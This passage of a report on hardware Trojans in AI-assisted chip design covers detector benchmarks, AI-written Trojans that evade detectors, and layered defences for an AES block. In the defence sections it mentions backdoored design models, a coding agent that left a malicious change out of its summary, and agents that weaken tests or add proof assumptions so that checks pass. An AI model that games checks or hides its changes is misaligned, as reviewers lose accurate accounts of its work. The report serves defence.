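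The problem is worse for detectors that judge individual gates, because even an infected circuit consists mostly of harmless ones. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) used Trust-Hub circuits with about 158 harmless gates for every Trojan gate. Their best detector by F1 found 69% of the Trojan gates, with a precision of 48% and 4.74 false alarms per 1,000 gates. They also calculated from an older detector's published results that about 95% of its alarms were false.

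The detector's 48% precision depends on how common Trojan gates are. In a block of a million gates containing a 50-gate Trojan, the same error rates would produce about 35 correct alarms and 4,700 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. Trojan gates tend to be connected, so an engineer could look first at places where alarms cluster. Whitten and colleagues also tested ways to explain alarms in terms of circuit structure, such as an unusually large number of inputs feeding one gate. These explanations should help an engineer dismiss false alarms faster.

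### How small benchmarks inflate scores

A detector can also score well because the test resembles its training data. Trust-Hub reuses host circuits, and several of its files differ mainly in the Trojan added. If one version is in the training data and another is in the test, most of the harmless gates in the test also appeared in training.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured this by changing how they chose the test set while keeping the data and detectors the same. They used 16 netlists built on five host circuits. The table gives the average F1 for two common methods that combine hundreds of decision trees.

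| Test set | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Gates drawn at random from all netlists | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| One netlist held back | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Every version of one host held back | 0.46 | 0.46 |

In the four hosts that had more than one version, 46,626 of the 46,628 harmless gates shared a name with a gate in another version, which shows how similar the files were. Five hosts are too few to predict the drop for other circuits, but all five showed the same pattern.

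*TrojanLoC* may have this problem despite its much larger dataset. The dataset contains up to five versions of each design, one clean and four with Trojans, and the paper doesn't mention keeping them together in its 80/20 split between training and test data. If the split was random, then for designs with five versions, more than 99% of the versions in the test set had at least one other version of the same design in the training set.

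Benchmarks for security bugs have a different shortcut, which is that models can sometimes draw on the original, public version of the design. The competition that supplied MARVEL's test chip, for example, starts from OpenTitan, whose code is public. In *AttackonCTF*, Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 50 vulnerabilities from three such competitions, including the one used for MARVEL. The models found 75–83% of them when they could draw on the original project. Detection dropped sharply after the researchers rewrote parts of the code without changing what the circuits did.

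Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models had been spotting differences from the original rather than reasoning about security. The rewriting also added harmless changes, which may have caused some of the drop because they could distract even a model that reasons well about security. MARVEL has no step that looks up the original design, but its models had probably seen OpenTitan's code in training. Comparing a block with a trusted original is sensible when a company has one, but a score obtained that way doesn't predict how well the tool will do on a new block.

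Small test sets also make detection rates less certain. *SecureRAG-RTL* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 14 designs with security vulnerabilities, so detecting one more raises the detection rate by about seven percentage points.

### Retraining GNN4TJ on AI-written Trojans

GNN4TJ did badly on Trojans written by language models. On *TrojanLoC*'s dataset, it failed to process 14% of the designs and classified only 27% of the rest correctly. Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve GNN4TJ in *TrojanGYM*.

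Robust-GNN4TJ replaces the earlier software for building the data-flow graph, which was slow or failed on some designs. Its training set is also larger, with 884 clean designs and 3,536 infected ones, up from 23 public designs. A language model wrote the added Trojans, which fall into four types: those that change the circuit's function, leak data, disable the circuit or waste power. The system has four separate detectors, each trained on the clean designs and one type of Trojan, and raises an alarm if any of the four does.

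The test used 14 infected designs from an earlier study. The original GNN4TJ detected none of them and ran out of time on five. A single detector retrained on all the data finished analysing every design but also detected none. The combination of four detectors detected seven.

Retraining on more data was not enough, but splitting the task by type of Trojan improved detection. Sreekumar and colleagues suggest that clean and infected designs looked too similar when one model learned all four types together. Their headline detection rate of 60% (6 of 10) excludes the four Trojans that change the circuit's function, a type that remained hard to separate from clean designs. With only 14 designs, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 77%.

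*TrojanGYM* reports no false-alarm rate for the combined detector, and the improvement is hard to judge without one, because a detector that flagged every design would have caught all 14. The combined detector flags a design if any one of the four detectors does, so their false alarms add up. If each wrongly flagged 5% of clean designs, independently of the others, the combination would wrongly flag $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%.

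In a further experiment, adaptive AI-generated Trojans evaded the improved detector in 36% of 64 attempts, and in 11 of 16 with the strongest model. About 40% of the attempts never produced a working design, because the code failed to compile or failed its testbench. Roughly 60% of the working designs evaded detection, so the detector stopped only about a quarter of all 64 attempts, not the 64% that Sreekumar and colleagues infer. Knechtel and colleagues give an evasion rate of 83%, which doesn't match the revised paper.

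Even the corrected figure may include some undetected Trojans that did not work. The testbenches checked that each circuit still did its normal job, but the paper describes no test of whether the Trojan did any harm when triggered.

A detector's score on a fixed set of Trojans doesn't predict how well it will do against an attacker who can try the detector first. Anyone can run a published detector on their own computer, so a company that relies on one should assume that a capable attacker has already tested their Trojan against it.

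### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses host circuits that don't appear in the training data in any version. The Trojans should also be new, written by people and models that supplied none of the training examples. Xiao, Xu and colleagues recommend publishing the scores for each host alongside the average, because a high score on an easy circuit can hide a failure on another. In their test with unseen hosts, recall was at least 92% on one circuit and at most 20% on another.

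The clean designs in a test set should be chosen as carefully as the infected ones. They should include circuits that AI has written or edited, since these will soon be common in real projects, and ordinary logic that rarely activates, such as error handling. The test set also needs many clean designs, because a detector that raises no false alarms on *n* clean modules could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean modules with no false alarms. *TrojanLoC*'s test set had about 880, so even with no false alarms it could have shown only that the rate was below about one in 300.

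To test a detector against adaptive attackers, its developers should first freeze the model and its alarm threshold. An independent team with access to the detector would then create new Trojans in a controlled setting. Before scoring, the testers should confirm that each circuit still works normally and that its Trojan works when triggered. They should put designs that fail either check in a separate count, since these are neither detections nor evasions. The developers can retrain on the Trojans they missed, but the next test has to use new ones.

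Agents built on language models also need repeated runs. When MacDonald and colleagues scanned the same firmware five times with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 16 of the 25 issues they could match by location appeared in only one run. More runs would find more bugs but would also add false alarms, so a fair comparison gives every tool the same number of runs and counts the hours engineers spend on the results.

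## Combining independent checks across the design flow

None of the detectors, proofs and tests described so far catches every kind of Trojan, so a company has to combine several. Combined checks protect a design best when they fail for different reasons.

### One encryption block, from request to chip

Suppose a company asks a design agent for a block that encrypts data with AES. The block takes a key and 128 bits of text, returns the encrypted text some clock cycles later, and has a status output that shows when it is busy. An attacker wants the key. The table lists eight defences in the order they act.

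| Defence | Compromise it withstands | What it shares with the other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted model | A backdoor that the company has removed or suppressed | Training data, if other models learned from the same public Verilog |
| Independently written specification | A design model that misreads or ignores a requirement | Its omissions, which carry over into the properties and tests |
| Locked security properties | An agent that weakens a check to get a pass | The specification and the formal tool |
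| Separately generated tests | Ordinary faults, and tests fitted to the code | The specification and the simulator |
| Information-flow proof | A key leak with a rare trigger | The formal tool, its assumptions and the list of secrets |
| Equivalence to a trusted reference | A rare change to the encrypted text | The formal tool and its assumptions |
| Human approval | Unauthorised changes to code or rules | The reports that the reviewer reads |
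| Tests of the finished chip | Factory defects and some factory tampering | The netlist, which supplies the expected results |

AES is easier to specify than most blocks because the US government published it as a standard, with worked examples. But the standard covers only the calculation, so an engineer has to specify when the block must erase an old key and who may use its test mode.

Before any RTL exists, a security engineer then writes properties such as "One cycle after the clear input turns on, the key register holds zero". The agent can read the properties but not change them, so it has to fix any circuit that violates them. The agent also chooses the names of internal registers, which may differ from the names in the properties. A short separate file can match the two sets of names, but a person has to check it, because a property matched to the wrong register leaves the intended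 one unchecked.

The equivalence check and the information-flow proof can each catch Trojans that the other misses. The reference might be an AES block that the company's engineers wrote for an earlier chip. Comparing the new block with it would expose a Trojan like the one Basu and colleagues built, which skips encryption rounds after a rare input sequence. If the old block has no status output, the comparison can't show whether the new block leaks the key through that output, but an information-flow proof can. The information-flow proof has to let the key influence the encrypted text, so it could miss a leak there, but the equivalence check covers that output.

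Factory tests come too late to keep a Trojan in the netlist out of the chip, and they would treat its behaviour as correct because their expected results come from the netlist. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) distinguishes these tests, which screen each copy of the chip, from characterisation, in which engineers check whether the design works across voltages, temperatures and software. Characterisation can use the worked examples from the AES standard, so its expected results don't have to come from the netlist. A laboratory can also measure whether the chip's power use reveals the key, which is the most direct test for the extra register that Yang and colleagues planted. A fix at this stage requires new wafers, which take about 12 weeks on average and 14–20 weeks for advanced processes, according to 2021 industry figures cited by Wang.

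### Assumptions that several checks share

Adding checkers doesn't help with errors they all share. If three models review the AES block against a specification that doesn't require erasing the key, all three may approve it even if it keeps the key. Having an engineer add that requirement to the specification would help more than adding a fourth model.

Different methods can share an assumption. Engineers usually switch test mode off when they compare the netlist with the RTL, because the RTL doesn't yet contain the wiring for factory tests. They may also leave it off in information-flow checks, because taint otherwise spreads through nearly the whole circuit. If they do, neither proof covers test mode, and the company needs a separate check that nobody can read the key through the test interface.

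Wang breaks independence into four parts: someone other than the design agent decides what to accept, someone else writes the requirements, the checks use different methods, and the agent can't see some of the tests. Buying models from three vendors does not guarantee any of these.

Research systems mostly lack an independent reference. Liu and colleagues' survey covers 63 systems that start from human-written material. Of these, 52 report results from a checker, but only two accept an explicit reference as input, such as an existing testbench or a trusted version of the design. Human teams have a similar weakness. David Landoll of Siemens EDA told Semiconductor Engineering that projects invariably start with an inadequate specification, and designers and verification engineers then each work from their own interpretation of it.

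### Layered schemes in the literature

Yang and colleagues recommend three layers of defence for safety-critical chips, but they measured only the first. Semantic Consensus Decoding suppresses the trigger while the model writes the code, a testbench checks the result, and formal verification and Trojan detection run after synthesis.

The later layers matter most when the first lets a trigger through. But the second layer doesn't stop the extra register in the paper's own experiments, which passes the testbench and would also pass a formal proof that covers only the circuit's outputs. The Trojan detectors in the third layer might catch this kind of attack, but Yang and colleagues didn't test them on it.

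Zang and colleagues match defences to four threats in a table:

| Threat | Suggested defences |
|---|---|
| Hardware Trojans | Analysis of the agent's intent, anomaly detection, cleaning of the code |
| Hallucinated or invalid designs | Structured reasoning, feedback from formal verification |
| Malicious rule files and scripts | Auditable generation, reasoning about rules, deterministic checkers |
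| Leaks of confidential data | Local models, training without pooling companies' data, added noise that hides individual examples |

This list of options is useful, but it doesn't specify an order or explain what happens when one defence fails. The evidence for the Trojan row is thin because two of the three works cited there are about attacks. *TrojanStego* concerns language models that secretly leak private data, and LATENT inserts Trojans into analogue circuits.

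Zang and colleagues also propose that agents deliver RTL together with formal properties that prove it meets the specification. Engineers would then trust a machine-checkable proof instead of the model. This works only if someone other than the agent controls the properties, since an agent that writes its own could prove something trivial.

Wang's scheme concentrates on the decision to accept a change. Before the agent starts, the company writes a contract that lists the requirements, the assumptions, the physical limits, the evidence it will demand and who can approve what. If *M* is the set of mandatory requirements, the company accepts a change only when

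$$\text{Protected} \land \text{Approved} \land \text{for every } r \in M \text{ some } e \text{ has } \text{Valid}(e) \land \text{Fresh}(e) \land \text{Authentic}(e)$$

"Protected" means that nobody has altered the contract without authorisation, and *e* is a piece of evidence for requirement *r*. For the AES block, a proof that covers only 20 clock cycles isn't valid evidence for a requirement that must always hold. A timing report on yesterday's netlist isn't fresh if the agent has since changed the RTL, and a "pass" that the agent typed into a log isn't authentic.

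Wang wrote a small program that applies such rules to invented records. It rejects out-of-date results and doesn't accept a bounded proof in place of a complete one. The program never ran real design tools, so it tests only the bookkeeping, not a chip's security.

Nobody appears to have tested a complete scheme from the first request to a finished chip. The VeriChat demonstration combined several checks, but only on one small block with a Trojan its developers had planted. Wang suggests a harder trial involving a long series of edits to one design. The testers would slip in an old timing report, a changed proof assumption, an altered reference test and a result from the wrong device, then count how many the scheme accepted. They would also compare the scheme with a well-run conventional process, which Wang accepts might do as well for less money.

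### Provenance records and protected files

A provenance record shows where a file came from and how it was made. For the AES block, it would list the versions of the specification, model and tools, the modules the agent retrieved, the tool settings, the results and the approver. It identifies each file by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. If the company signs the record, the layout team can confirm that the netlist it received is the one that passed the equivalence check. If a supplier later discovers a backdoor in its model, the company can look up every block the model wrote.

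Liu and colleagues found that only six of the 63 research systems produce logs, provenance records or records of human review. They also point out that an out-of-date constraints file or an incompatible library can spoil a layout made from a correct netlist, so these records have to cover those files too.

*LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026) argues that a standardised flow with checks at each stage makes hidden modification harder because it leaves a provenance trace. This holds for changes made after a recorded step, because the hash no longer matches. But if the model wrote the Trojan, the record will show that the model wrote the file, not that the file contains a Trojan. Wang also notes that a record can be authentic even when the test it documents is weak.

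A company can also check for tampering by repeating the synthesis on a second computer with the same inputs, tool versions and settings, then comparing the two netlists. A difference may reveal tampering on one machine, although some tools give slightly different results each time unless engineers fix their random seeds. The check misses a tampered library that both machines use, because the netlists will still match. A language model's output is harder to reproduce, because hosted models change and usually pick words partly at random, so it is safer to store the RTL the model wrote than to rely on generating it again.

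Read-only permissions keep an agent from editing its own tests, but sometimes a test is wrong. Wang lets the agent propose a correction, which a person must then approve as a new version of the contract. Without that approval, an agent could appear to solve a timing problem by allowing a slower clock, or get a proof to pass by adding an assumption that rules out the failure.

The company has to protect the results as well as the tests. A program that the agent can't modify should run each tool and record whether the run passed, failed, timed out or crashed. Otherwise a crash may count as a pass, much as it did in the faulty reward that *iCoder-27B* described.

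### Human approval and the agent's own account

An agent can usually explain what it did. Zang and colleagues want each explanation to connect the engineer's goal, such as fixing a timing violation, to the specific edit, such as adding a buffer on a certain wire. That helps a reviewer find the edit and judge whether it makes sense.

A model's explanation of its own edit is weak evidence that the edit is safe, because a hijacked or backdoored model can describe a Trojan as a bug fix. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the coding agent left the malicious change out of its summary. A reviewer should therefore start with a list of changed lines produced by an ordinary comparison program and with reports that come straight from the design tools. Venkatesan argues that validating the output is essential because tools for looking inside AI models are not widely available to chip designers.

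Liu and colleagues want companies to specify who may make each of the decisions that "human approval" can mean, such as changing the agent's plan, overruling a tool, accepting a remaining risk or authorising an irreversible step. For the AES block, the engineer who runs the agent could reasonably change its plan, but a security engineer from another team should decide whether to accept an unfinished proof about the key. If the security engineer accepts it, the record should still show the proof as unfinished.

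### What official guidance covers

The most detailed official guidance comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which released two reports on August 25, 2026 about application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for a particular use. Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, says programmes of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, must already use accredited suppliers and processes unless they request a waiver. It says the new guidance recommends extra checks for any work done outside that system.

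The threat catalogue has 18 categories, including design requirements, IT systems, EDA software and bought-in blocks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The second report covers the lowest of three planned levels of assurance and deals with role-based access, protected design environments, design repositories and criteria for accepting design files. Programmes choose from several mitigations for each threat. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Levels of Assurance Definitions and Applications* (2022) describes the same approach, in which a programme first determines its level and can then write the chosen measures into its protection plan.

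Rambus's account mentions no AI agents. An agent sold as part of a design tool would presumably fall under EDA software. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), a guide for reprogrammable chips, already lists tampering with the vendor's design software as a threat. But a general rule about software doesn't settle who may approve an agent's changes or whether two models count as independent.

The ASIC guidance also fits the AES block imperfectly. Rambus reports that it mostly leaves confidentiality to other security rules, so a Trojan that only leaks a key may be partly outside its scope. But according to PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development*, the catalogue requires designers to ensure that nobody can remove or weaken the physical layout's protections against side-channel attacks, such as those that measure power use. An agent rewarded for saving area or power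 could accidentally remove or weaken these protections.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still setting priorities. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) calls for provenance and traceability throughout a chip's life, different levels of assurance for different uses, and verification that continues after the first release. It covers AI as a way to analyse designs and as hardware to protect, but not as a designer that an attacker might compromise. A separate part of NIST works on AI agents and was collecting public comments on their security in March 2026. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026) is one of those comments.

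MITRE's *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025) lists design flaws rather than ways to attack a design flow. SecurityWeek counts 11 entries, five of them kept from the 2021 list. The top entry is sensitive information left in a resource when somebody else starts to use it. In the AES block, that would be an old key left in a register. Another entry covers debug and test interfaces with poor access control. MITRE's *2025 CWE MIHW Suggested Use Cases* (2025) suggests building review checklists from the list. This works whether a person or an AI introduced the flaw, but it doesn't cover how a company can protect its agent.

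EDA companies offer advice and products instead of a common rule. Adam Sherer of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that the company often starts customer discussions with MITRE's wider catalogue, then moves on to formal proof, rule-based checks and tests of what the design should never do. For agents, vendors rely mainly on access limits and on approval points that the customer sets. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agentic AI* reports that tool vendors and chipmakers are still unsure how much freedom to give AI.

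### Costs and engineers' objections

Separating design and verification teams is an old idea. Tim Schneider of the chip company Arteris recalled in Semiconductor Engineering that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had outlined a process in which the people who verify a design can't be those who implemented it. The objection is cost, which Landoll warned would double with cross-checking. Mike Borza of Synopsys considers red teams, groups that a company pays to attack its own products, very worthwhile, but says the expense makes companies hesitate.

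AI review is far cheaper. Zang and colleagues mention a cost of $30 for a debugging session with GPT-4o, and newer models can do more for less. The low price makes it tempting to add another model when the company needs another person or an independent specification.

Many commercial companies doubt that they need protection against Trojans. Landoll compares such protection to insuring a house against an alien attack, and says that commercial customers worry much more about ordinary bugs and leaks. Suppliers tend to adopt measures against deliberate tampering when a customer requires them. The companies' doubt is reasonable while nobody has documented a real attack on an AI design flow. However, locked properties and separate tests also catch ordinary mistakes, so the risk of sabotage doesn't have to justify their whole cost. Mistakes are common. In a 2024 industry survey cited by Wang, only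 14% of chip projects reported success with their first silicon, and 75% ran late.

Late projects also make engineers reluctant to repeat checks after every edit. Wang proposes to reuse evidence that a change doesn't affect. Let *V* be the time needed to repeat all the checks, *Λ* the share of that time that a change makes necessary, and *O* the extra time spent on keeping records. Reuse saves time only if

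$$O < (1 - \Lambda)V$$

In a hypothetical example, a change takes 100 hours: 20 to write, 10 to review and 70 to verify. An agent that writes 20 times faster cuts the total only to 81 hours. If the company also spends four hours on records that let it reuse three-quarters of the verification evidence, the total falls to 32.5 hours. If the edit affects everything, none of the evidence can be reused, and the total is 85 hours because the records still take four hours.

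Reuse also carries a security risk because it depends on a complete list of what each result relies on. An agent might change how another block produces the clear signal without changing the AES block itself. If the list omits that connection, the company will keep the old proof that the key gets erased, although the finished chip may never erase it.

Small teams may lack the resources for the full scheme. Wang suggests that they at least make the reference checks and physical constraints read-only for the agent, require approval for any change to them, and keep some tests hidden from the agent.
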